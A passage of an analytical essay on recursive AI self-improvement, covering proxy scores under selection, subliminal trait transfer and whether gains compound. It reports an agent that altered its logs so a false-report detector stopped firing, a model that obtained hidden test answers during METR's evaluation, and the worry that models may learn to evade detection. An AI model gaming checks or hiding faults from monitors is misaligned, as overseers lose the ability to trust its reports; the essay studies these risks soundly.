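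The laboratories hold the figures that would show how much of this direction now comes from AI. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much computing goes to AI-directed experiments, or on how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas that an AI proposed. The second figure would be especially useful because a model can write 80 percent of the code for a successor that people designed, or can contribute a single idea that matters more than all the code around it.

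## Whether the objective survives a writer that does not care about it

If AI supplies more of the ideas for its successors, people will depend more on the scores they set beforehand. They can easily keep a score unchanged by storing the objective in a file that no agent can edit, as in A-Evolve-Training. But a file preserves only the wording of an objective or the formula for a score, and an AI that follows either may still not do what people wanted.

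Valuing the purpose gives a writer a reason to look for that difference. Without that reason, it will look only if it is prompted to or if something in the loop rewards looking.

### What selection does to a proxy

A test tends to overstate the quality of whatever wins it, even if nobody cheats. Suppose that a writer produces 100 versions of a program, and the evaluator gives each one the score

$$S = Q + e.$$

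Here $Q$ is the version's true quality, and the error $e$ is the part of the score unrelated to quality, such as luck with the test questions or a trick that earns marks. We also assume that $Q$ and $e$ are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread. The unit is one standard deviation of quality.

Independent variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the middle, which puts the winning score at about 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average they also contribute equally to the winner's lead. The winner is therefore truly better than average by only about 1.8. In general, the average quality of a version with score $s$ is

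$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s,$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the two standard deviations.

A gain of 1.8 is still large, since even a perfect test would have yielded only 2.5. If the error was luck, a fresh set of questions removes it, and the next round starts from the winner's true quality. But an error caused by a flaw in the test can carry over into later rounds, because the winner's code may exploit the flaw and its successors inherit that code. The table assumes that every round tries 100 variations on the last winner, with the same spreads as before.

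| Rounds | Gain in score when the flaw stays | True gain | Overstatement when the flaw stays | Overstatement with fresh questions each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 17.7 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 35.5 | 17.7 | 17.7 | 1.8 |

This case is optimistic, because real improvements usually get harder to find while a flaw may stay just as easy to exploit. If the spread of true quality among the candidates falls to a third and the spread of the error stays the same, one round raises the score by about 2.6 and the quality by less than 0.3.

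Selection can even make the program worse. This happens when exploiting the flaw costs enough quality, or more exactly when

$$\rho\,\sigma_e < -\sigma_Q,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between quality and error. With an error spread twice that of quality and a correlation of −0.6, the best of 100 scores about 4.0 above average but is 0.3 worse than average. Choosing from 1,000 candidates would increase the loss to about 0.4, so a more productive writer would do more harm.

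### A check that stopped finding the fault

Real exploits are often cruder than a bell curve suggests, because a single trick can get a perfect score. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) reports an example from its system of agents that edit their own scaffolds.

The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out what looked like a tool call and its result without calling the tool. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed when none had run. The researchers used the machine to search for an agent that would not make such false reports.

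Researchers scored each agent on three programming tasks. An agent earned up to one point per task for having no false reports in its records. If it had none, it could earn a second point for using tools in every call to the model. To detect false reports, software added markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. If those markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The agents could not read the detection code while they edited themselves.

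Over 150 rounds, one agent reached an average of 1.67 points by honest means. Edits in its line had improved the records of tool use and then tried several remedies, including removing claims about tools that had not run. Another agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits in its line. It had changed its record-keeping so that the markers the check looked for no longer appeared, although it had been told not to change them. The check therefore found nothing even though the fault was still there.

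The score therefore ranked an agent that still had the fault above one that had partly fixed it. Since the Darwin machine is more likely to select high scorers as parents, it would tend to produce more descendants of the faulty agent. The archive still held the more honest agent, but someone had to examine more than the scores to recognise it.

It is hard to tell why the model made this edit. Its code comments describe a move to a more structured record, which a programmer might make in good faith, and the model could not read the check. Selection would have rewarded the edit whatever the reason. But Zhang and colleagues found that gaming was more frequent when agents could read the check, so accident is unlikely to explain all of the gaming.

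### When the treatment of cheating decides the result

METR (2026) ran into a similar problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

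METR says a model cheats when it improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. As a result, METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended mainly on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

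| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate is not fixed.

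An evaluator in a bootstrapping loop has to compare systems this way. Suppose one candidate solves 50 tasks honestly and passes 20 more by cheating, while another solves 60 honestly. If the evaluator only counts passed tests, it keeps the candidate that cheated, by 70 to 60. If the loop then trains its next model on that candidate's successful attempts, 20 of the 70 training examples will be examples of cheating.

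METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such misbehaviour. It said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The number of detected incidents is itself a proxy for how much a model misbehaves, so developers who select models for a low number may get better behaviour or better concealment. METR approves of OpenAI's practice of not training models against what their written reasoning reveals, because such training would push them to hide their intentions.

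### Would a writer that cared have done better?

A programmer who wanted truthful reports would check whether the reports had become truthful. She would not need a rule against disabling the detector, because disabling it would defeat her purpose. She would also care about flaws that the rules missed because nobody had foreseen them. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve discovered missing constraints in much the same way.

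However, both cases fit poorly with a merely indifferent writer. The instruction to leave the markers alone was part of the request, and METR's definition of cheating includes using methods that the task rules out. A model that only did what the prompt asked would have obeyed, and would have had no reason to look for hidden answers. A disposition to get high scores would explain the cheating better, and a model could have one while being indifferent to the purpose of the test. Training that rewards high scores is a plausible source of this disposition.

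Caring about the purpose might still have prevented the cheating, but developers would first have to train a model to care. They would need some score to tell whether the training had worked, and a model could score well without caring, which is the original problem again. A model that valued something close to the purpose might also steer the work towards its own version of that purpose and resist correction.

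Better evaluators are a more practical remedy. In the earlier example, retesting the winner on independent questions lowers its expected score from 3.5 to 1.8, which exposes the overstatement. Averaging four independent tests from the start raises the true gain from about 1.8 to 2.2. Four tests that share the same flaw don't provide this benefit, and a fresh test becomes another target once it has been used to choose enough winners.

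Developers can also prevent the writer from changing the evaluator. In the Darwin machine, agents could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents, and Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. But the agent that gamed the check changed the records the evaluator used, not the evaluator itself. In a safer design, software outside the agent would record every tool call, so that the agent could edit neither the evaluator nor the records.

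I would not expect any fixed evaluator to be enough indefinitely, since a more capable writer can find flaws that earlier writers missed.

### Traits that nobody encoded

A loop can also go wrong if the writer adds preferences and habits of its own. An AI that does not value the encoded objective may still have these, and when its output becomes training data, the next model can pick them up even if the writer did not intend it.

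Alex Cloud and colleagues described an extreme form of this in 2025, which they called *subliminal learning*. The experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, in its prompt that it loves owls.
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, and software discards any answer that contains anything else.
3. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never receives the prompt about owls.
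4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the owl, although the lists it trained on contain only numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports a later version in which the teacher favored cats and both models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After training on about 25,800 lists, students named the cat in 3 to 87 percent of answers, depending on the training method.

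The 3 percent came from full fine-tuning, which can adjust every weight. The 87 percent came from *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which uses less compute. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank $r$, which limits how many independent directions it can have, was 1.

Researchers disagreed about what this difference meant. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt. A student model trained on lists from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 percent when tested with an empty one. The untrained model's rate was 8.9 percent.

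Feng and colleagues traced the pattern across ranks to the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. With the learning rate tuned separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. Full fine-tuning also transferred it strongly once the student had 500,000 different lists, but repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times was not an adequate substitute.

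Subliminal learning is therefore not confined to LoRA, and a large training set does not prevent it if all the data comes from the same teacher. The finding about prompts still holds, because Feng and colleagues trained and tested their students with the same default prompt. A trait may therefore be strong in one setting and almost absent in another.

Other replications have been mixed. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but less consistently in open-weight ones. Nief and colleagues found it in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) used a prompt to give the teacher its preference and found meaningful transfer in only one of four models. Prompting also failed to transfer a more complex target, the phrase "AI is superior to humans". Most studies test simple preferences, so they are weak evidence that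 a writer would pass on a detailed goal by accident.

### Why the starting point matters

Unrelated data can carry a trait from one model to another, and a small image classifier makes this easier to see. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analyse a network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and some extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to recognise digits, but its extra outputs are not trained. The student starts with the same weights the teacher started with and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. It never trains on a digit or a label, yet it recognises digits much better than chance.

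Both sets of outputs depend on the same inner layers. When the teacher learned digits, those layers changed, which changed its extra outputs too. To match the extra outputs, the student has to change its own inner layers, which also affects its digit outputs.

For a single training step on a single example, Li and colleagues show that the student's digit outputs change by approximately

$$\Delta z \approx \eta\,\eta_T\, M M^{\top} g.$$

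Here $g$ is the direction that improves the teacher's digit outputs, and $\eta$ and $\eta_T$ are the learning rates of the student and the teacher. The matrix $M$ describes how adjusting the extra outputs affects the digit outputs. To find out whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, one multiplies the change by $g$:

$$g^{\top} M M^{\top} g = \lVert M^{\top} g \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so under this approximation the student never moves away from what the teacher learned. If the student and teacher start with different weights, two different matrices replace $M$ and $M^{\top}$, and the result can be positive or negative. The exact guarantee covers only the simplified case. Li and colleagues argue that part of it holds over many steps, and in their experiments the effect occurred only when the student and teacher started with the same weights.

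This condition holds somewhat less strictly for language models. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. A related effect, in which the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of continuing numbers, also occurs between different models. Follow-up work attributes this to faint traces of the preference in the text, which people and AI judges can often find.

The risk therefore depends on how a loop makes its successors. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on work it had produced and preferred, so their loop meets the condition for subliminal learning. A company that trains a new base model from scratch mostly avoids this risk, though the new model can still learn whatever is visible in the old model's text.

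### Habits that pass between agents

A preference for deleting files could do more harm in a coding agent than a preference for owls. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for harmless tasks such as producing reports. They removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "erase" or "purge", and trained a student model on the rest. They then gave the student ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a milder action.

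They also trained two comparison students. One student's teacher was trained on random harmless tasks. The other's was trained on the same tasks as the deleting teacher, but with reversible actions instead of deletion. All the models in the table are versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Chose a destructive action first when nothing was executed (%) | Episodes that ended in permanent destruction when actions were executed (%) |
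|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of the teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4 | 5.4 |
| Student of the teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5 | 33.9 |

Some of the first effect did not come from the teacher's habit, which is why the comparison students matter. Students learned from short plans to act immediately, and their actions were sometimes destructive. When the agents could investigate before acting, the comparison students chose a destructive action first about as rarely as the original model, but the deleting teacher's student still made that choice far more often.

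The size of the effect is uncertain. Three training runs of the main student gave rates of 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 percent in the first test. With a Llama teacher and Qwen students, the average rate rose from 16.2 to 25.5 percent, but one of the three students fell below the original. These results suggest that a habit can pass between model families, but they do not give a reliable estimate of how often it will.

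An AI auditor that inspected the training data removed only one of 1,200 plans, and the average transfer did not fall. Dang and colleagues could not identify what carried the habit, but they suggest the filter may have. The filter had removed between 39 and 84 percent of the deleting teacher's plans, so the remaining selection of tasks might have contained information that no single plan did.

The student's general ability was largely intact. It scored 65.7 percent on a broad knowledge test, where the original scored 68.4, and 73.2 percent on school mathematics, where the original scored 70.4. It also mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions on destructive actions. But its default behavior had changed where the instructions left a choice open, much as an indifferent programmer's attitude might show only where the tax rules are ambiguous. An evaluator that measured only coding skill and obedience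 to clear instructions could approve such a successor.

### Whether small changes grow

Results from one generation do not establish what would happen over many. In a post on supervising AIs that improve AIs, the researcher Quintin Pope describes how a small bias could grow. A model might clean its successor's training data by removing texts it finds implausible. If it is slightly prejudiced against some group, it will tend to keep hostile texts about that group and discard favourable ones. The successor trains on what remains, becomes more prejudiced and filters the next set more harshly.

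Pope tentatively considers improvements to training data riskier than improvements to algorithms, because data determines much of what a model does, while a faster way to multiply matrices does not favour any particular set of values. By this reasoning, a writer's traits matter little when it speeds up a kernel and much more when it writes or selects training examples.

A simple model separates growth from decay. Let $b_0$ be the strength of a small trait in the first model, and suppose that each successor has $r$ times as much of it as its predecessor. After $t$ generations the strength is

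$$b_t = r^t b_0.$$

After five generations, about 3 percent of the trait remains if $r$ is 0.5, while the trait has grown more than sevenfold if $r$ is 1.5. Dang and colleagues did not run a second generation, but in a smaller test with shell commands, the students were always less biased than their teachers. The teachers preferred one command in 80 to 100 percent of tasks, and the students in 5 to 55 percent. Many traits may therefore fade if they are passed on by imitation alone.

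Selection can reverse this if a trait also raises the score, because the evaluator then favours it in every round. A habit of exploiting flaws in a coding test raises the score, unlike a fondness for owls, so it is the kind of trait most likely to survive. Zhang and colleagues warn that a loop could amplify misaligned behaviour over generations if its benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, but they report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents they produced.

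### Losing the objective and losing the ability

A faulty score can make a self-improvement loop fail in two ways, which need different tests. The loop can produce systems that are more capable but no longer serve the intended objective, or systems that are no more capable than before because the score has stopped measuring capability.

The second failure appears in Ren and colleagues' rerun of the Darwin machine, whose large gain did not carry over to other benchmarks. Testing on new coding tasks is enough to reveal this failure and distinguish it from the fixed-model ceiling in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. At that ceiling, the score and the results on new tasks would both level off, whereas with a broken proxy the score can keep rising while those results stay flat.

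New coding tasks may not reveal that a loop has lost its objective, because the successor may still do well on them. Finding hidden answers can take considerable programming skill, and the student that deleted files had lost little of its general ability. To detect this failure, people have to test what the system does when instructions are ambiguous, when cheating would be rewarded, or when a good score and a good result conflict.

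Losing ability tends to slow the loop, because a system that writes bad code is poor at producing its successor, but the loop can continue at full speed after the objective is lost. For example, a successor that deletes too readily can still write excellent training code, and the loop will keep it as long as the evaluator measures only the code.

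## Whether the gains compound, whatever the writer values

A self-improvement loop can produce successors for years and still achieve little if each round adds less than the one before. Several critics of the intelligence explosion expect such diminishing returns for reasons unrelated to values, so their arguments apply equally whether or not the AI writing the code values its objective.

Suppose that the first round makes a system 20 percent more capable. The table shows its capability after further rounds, as a multiple of its starting level, under three assumptions about the later gains.

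| Rounds | Each gain is half the previous one | The gain is 20% divided by the number of the round | Every gain is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.46 | 1.75 | 6.19 |
| 50 | 1.46 | 2.39 | about 9,100 |

If the gains halve each round, the total never passes about 1.46 times the start. If they shrink more slowly, as in the middle column, the total has no limit, but it reaches only about 4.3 times the start after a thousand rounds. All three cases look the same after one round, which is all the RSI-Prime researchers measured when they trained a model to be a better trainer.

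### A better brain in the same surroundings

In 2017 François Chollet, the engineer who created the Keras neural network software, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Crivello quotes Chollet's summary of it in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet describes the brain as one part of a system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture, and argues that the environment is the current limit on human intelligence. On this view, a cleverer brain would gain little if everything around it stayed the same. Likewise, if a model produced a better training method, the method would still need chips, training data and a test of whether it worked.

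Chollet also argues from experience that billions of human brains have lived and none has designed a greater intelligence on its own (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). But none of those people could copy a brain, edit it and test the result overnight, which is routine with a scaffold. They also had only what one person can learn in a lifetime, whereas a language model starts from a large share of what people have published.

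Chollet's argument about bottlenecks is better. In his AI Podcast interview, *François Chollet*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but expects no explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. His example is science. The first people to work in a field find the large, easy results. Their successors need longer training and bigger teams, and spend more of their time keeping up with one another. The money and labour spent on science therefore grow rapidly, while important discoveries, in Chollet's judgement, arrive at a roughly steady rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites similar findings for industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research.

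A discovery in physics, though, produces more physicists only slowly, through schools and budgets, while one that makes AI models better at research adds to the research workforce directly. We can't infer from the history of science whether that addition would outpace the growing difficulty of research, because science has never had researchers of this kind.

### The compiler that improved itself once

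In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 essay for The New Yorker, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang uses the example of compilers, the programs that translate the code people write into instructions a computer can run.

Suppose an old compiler produces slow programs, and someone writes the source code for a new compiler whose programs run twice as fast. The old compiler has to translate this code, so the new compiler is itself slow and needs, say, 60 minutes for a large job. It then translates its own source code, and the resulting version does the same job in 30 minutes, so the program has improved itself. But if the faster version translates the source code again, it produces an identical copy that is no faster. Programmers have used this technique, called bootstrapping, since the 1960s. Chiang points out that the large advances in compilers since then came from people.

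The compiler stops improving because it only finds a faster way to carry out the design it receives. A language model that rewrites its scaffold can propose a different design, and GPT-4's improver in the STOP experiment got better over several rounds. Chiang's comparison is therefore a good argument against expecting one fixed technique to keep producing gains, but a weak one against a loop whose writer can come up with new techniques.

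Chiang also imagines an AI as capable as a person that spends a hundred person-years on one task. At a thousand lines of code a day, it could almost write Windows XP, which reportedly had 45 million lines. He considers this far short of writing an AI more intelligent than itself. But lines of code are a poor measure of how hard that would be, because most of a language model's ability is in its weights, and the program that trains them is far shorter than an operating system.

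Chiang is more persuasive on what "more intelligent" would have to mean. In a passage in The Mac Observer's *The Singularity*, he asks how far anyone can optimise one system for every possible situation, including ones nobody has met before. He accepts that some improvement is possible, but objects that an intelligence explosion implies essentially no limit. Bootstrapping requires much less, because a loop that became ten times better at AI research and then hit the limit Chiang expects would still transform the field.

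### Losses along the way

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on training language models, expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect, because part of each gain is lost to friction. He still accepts that models now help build models and that this will bring large gains.

Some of the gain disappears because the targets are narrow. An agent can reduce a model's test loss or raise one reward, but users may not find the new model more useful. The best researchers make many changes work together and watch many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90 percent of the challenge of good post-training is getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse at other tasks. If he is right, RSI-Prime's improvement on PostTrainBench may have come mostly from the easier part of the job. He remembers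 similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, a family of methods for finding network designs and settings automatically, but it never changed how he worked.

Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. Copies of a model tend to have similar ideas, and someone has to find work for all of them. Lambert thinks that a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, that some people could use 30 or 40, and that few could think of 300 tasks a day. He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If workers can divide a share $p$ of a job among themselves but cannot divide the rest, $N$ workers speed up the whole job by a factor of

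$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}.$$

With $p = 0.9$, ten agents make the job about 5.3 times as fast, a hundred make it 9.2 times as fast, and ten thousand make it just under 10 times as fast.

People also decide who gets computing power. Lambert estimates that the local improvements agents now make cost under $1 million a day, and doubts that companies will set aside billions of dollars' worth of computing for AI to experiment with the whole process of building a model.

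Lambert's judgements rest on his experience as a practitioner rather than on measurements, and the shares of work in Amdahl's law can change. If better models took over half of the remaining tenth of the job, the maximum speed-up would double from ten to twenty. Lambert expects AI to take over more of the work, including some decisions about model design, but doubts that it will find the next big idea, such as a way for models to keep learning after training. A loop that loses a third of every gain can still compound, so the size of the losses matters more than whether there are any.

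### How long one round takes

In Live Science, the computer scientist Peter Bentley names hardware, training and real-world testing as practical obstacles. These limit how often a self-improvement loop can repeat. An agent can rewrite a scaffold in minutes, but training a large model can take months, and new chips take years to design and manufacture. Testing how people use a product takes at least as long as they take to use it.

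Suppose each round raises capability by 20 percent. If the first round takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into one year, and capability becomes infinite by the end of it. If each round instead takes at least a month, capability can grow no more than about ninefold a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that, in general, growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time per round rapidly approaches zero. The paper also identifies a neglected kind of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

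Bentley's obstacles therefore rule out the most extreme form of intelligence explosion, at least while they last. They still allow gains to compound quickly, since ninefold growth every year would be enormous for almost any other technology.

### The point at which research speeds itself up

Economists combine Chollet's growing difficulty and the growing AI workforce in one model. Let $r$ be the *returns to software research*, the number of times AI software's efficiency doubles each time the total research to date doubles.

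Suppose that AI does all the research, and that the effective number of AI researchers grows in step with software efficiency. After one doubling of efficiency, the next requires $2^{1/r}$ times as much work, but there are twice as many researchers to do it. The time needed for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r - 1}.$$

Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, and continues but slows down if $r$ is below 1. For example, each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the last when $r$ is 1.2, and about 19 percent more when $r$ is 0.8.

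A shortage of computing power for experiments makes acceleration harder. An idea for a training method is worth little until someone tries it, and better software does not make more chips. Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers, with the same computers to share, multiplies useful research by only $2^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Acceleration then requires

$$\alpha r > 1.$$

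If $\alpha$ is 0.5, twice as many researchers produce only 41 percent more research, and progress accelerates only if $r$ exceeds 2. An $r$ of 1.2, which produced acceleration before, now makes each doubling take 26 percent longer than the last.

Experiments are already the largest use of computing in AI development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. But more efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, and a better researcher may need fewer experiments, as Gwern's active learner needed fewer labels. One study tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for experiments, but its results were inconclusive.

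In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought concluded that, if AI automated AI research, the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to software research. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Eth and Davidson's work as evidence that past software progress did not meet the condition for acceleration without additional feedback. These findings are compatible because people did most of the past research, and better software did not increase their number.

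### Estimates of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that AI has taken over all research. They follow an improvement around the loop in three steps: research makes algorithms more efficient, efficient algorithms make models more capable, and capable models add to research. The strength of each link is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 percent change in another. Progress accelerates without any growth in human staff or computing power if

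$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort. Their ratio, $g_A/g_R$, measures the return to research. $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the effect of efficiency on capability, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the effect of capability on research effort.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their rough value for the return to research is 1, and their value for $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is 6.5. The remaining term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual increase has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. This makes the product about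 0.6, too low for acceleration to sustain itself, although they find ample evidence that the effect has been getting stronger.

This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. They also list other estimates of efficiency growth, and the table shows how each would change the threshold if everything else stayed the same.

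| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Initial training at the largest scale | 18% |
| 3 times | Initial training | 15% |
| 3.5 times | The whole development process | 13% |
| 10 times | The whole development process, in a newer estimate | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, the observed 9 percent would already be enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

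The figure of 9 percent is also doubtful. The evidence on how much AI helps researchers consists largely of their own estimates, which are 1.4 to 2 times in one survey of technical workers and about 4 times in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Another method in the same paper multiplies the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers by a number for how much extra ability counts compared with extra copies. Estimates of that number in older studies range from 0.15 to 0.3, so the product would be 0.09 only if laboratories spent 30 to 60 percent of their research budgets this way. The real share is unknown but probably lower, so the feedback calculated by this method is probably weaker than 9 percent.

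Even if the feedback crosses the threshold, it may later fall back below it. Suppose training requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process infinitely efficient halves the total cost, and then the gains stop. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, so faster kernels might produce a spurt that ends because the search for better model designs has not kept up.

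In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors review the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data, experiments and computing power. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why speed is a poor sign

Recent results from AI laboratories have not settled whether the gains compound. In a September 2026 article titled "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but on well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues allow for such a difference, because abilities that help optimise algorithms could accelerate while more broadly useful ones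 do not.

The absence of a visible explosion is weaker evidence than it may seem. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* borrows an idea from the study of epidemics, where a disease spreads if each infected person infects more than one other. Its reproduction number for AI research is

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

For a small gain in capability, $a$ is how much the gain could raise later research productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of this benefit that survives testing, review and deployment, and $\sigma$ is how much harder further progress has become. Suppose a gain could raise productivity by 30 percent, half of the benefit survives, and harder problems reduce productivity by 20 percent. Then $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is 0.75, and the effect fades from one generation to the next. If faster review lets 80 percent of the benefit survive, $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ rises to 1.2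 and the effect grows. Faster review could therefore push the loop past the threshold without changing the model.

In the simplest version of this model, more staff and computers speed up progress without changing $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$. A rich laboratory can therefore progress faster below the threshold of one than a poorer laboratory just above it. The length of a development cycle also limits the speed of progress. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the effect of a gain can grow by at most 44 percent a year. Acceleration this gradual would be hard to distinguish from the effects of a larger budget. The reproduction number can also fall below one again as research gets harder.

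### Reasons to expect the turning point soon

Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, as AI took over research and engineering. The AI workers would need no sleep and would become more capable every month. By Amdahl's law, tasks that must wait for a person limit how much the extra workers can speed up the research. Their growing ability could matter more than their number, because better models can take over such tasks.

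Others point to the speed of recent progress. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the British prime minister told a parliamentary committee that self-building AI was bringing the world to a "dangerous tipping point". He relied on research by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, which found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, was doubling in under five months by February, and grew faster still with later models. This is strong evidence of acceleration in one field, but it does not show how much of the acceleration came from AI's contribution to research.

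Laboratories improve one another's work through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs, so gains can compound across laboratories even when they would not compound within any one of them. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and improvements passing between them add 0.4 in each direction, the combined number is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

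Gains can also compound through revenue. Better models earn more, which buys more chips and eases the shortage of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues leave this effect out of their main estimate of 0.6 because they expect it to be slower, so that figure may understate the total feedback. The effect requires only customer demand for better AI, which is much the same force as Drexler's tropism.

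Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, describes a disagreement over whether language models can supply the ideas that improvement needs in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). Some people think the models mainly match patterns in what came before and cannot make the necessary conceptual leaps. Others think even a model with limited imagination has enough human ideas to work with, and can quickly build and test systems unlike itself. Zittrain notes that some of the boldest expectations from 10 or 15 years ago have come true, and that many leaders of AI companies believe they are close. He also thinks anyone with a firm timetable is deluded or selling something.

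### Where caring about the result could matter

None of these models has a term for what the writer values. If those values affect whether gains compound, they must do so by changing a quantity already in the models, most likely how much useful research a more capable system does.

Weston and Foerster write that each major advance in AI, from image recognition to the training of reasoning models, took people considerable effort and involved many small results, wrong directions and dead ends. Someone who wants an advance has a reason to keep going after a failure, to abandon a direction that isn't working and to ask whether the problem was worth solving. An indifferent writer would need something else to make it do each of these things.

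Persistence is the easiest to supply because ordinary code can keep an agent working. Such code could have kept the agents that stopped early on the NeurIPS questions going, but more time alone would not have given them better ideas.

Noticing a dead end is partly a calculation. Suppose that a new training method has an even chance of being sound, and that a sound method shows a gain in one trial out of five. An unsound method never shows one. After ten trials without a gain, the probability that the method is sound is

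$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8^{10}}{0.5 \times 0.8^{10} + 0.5} \approx 0.10.$$

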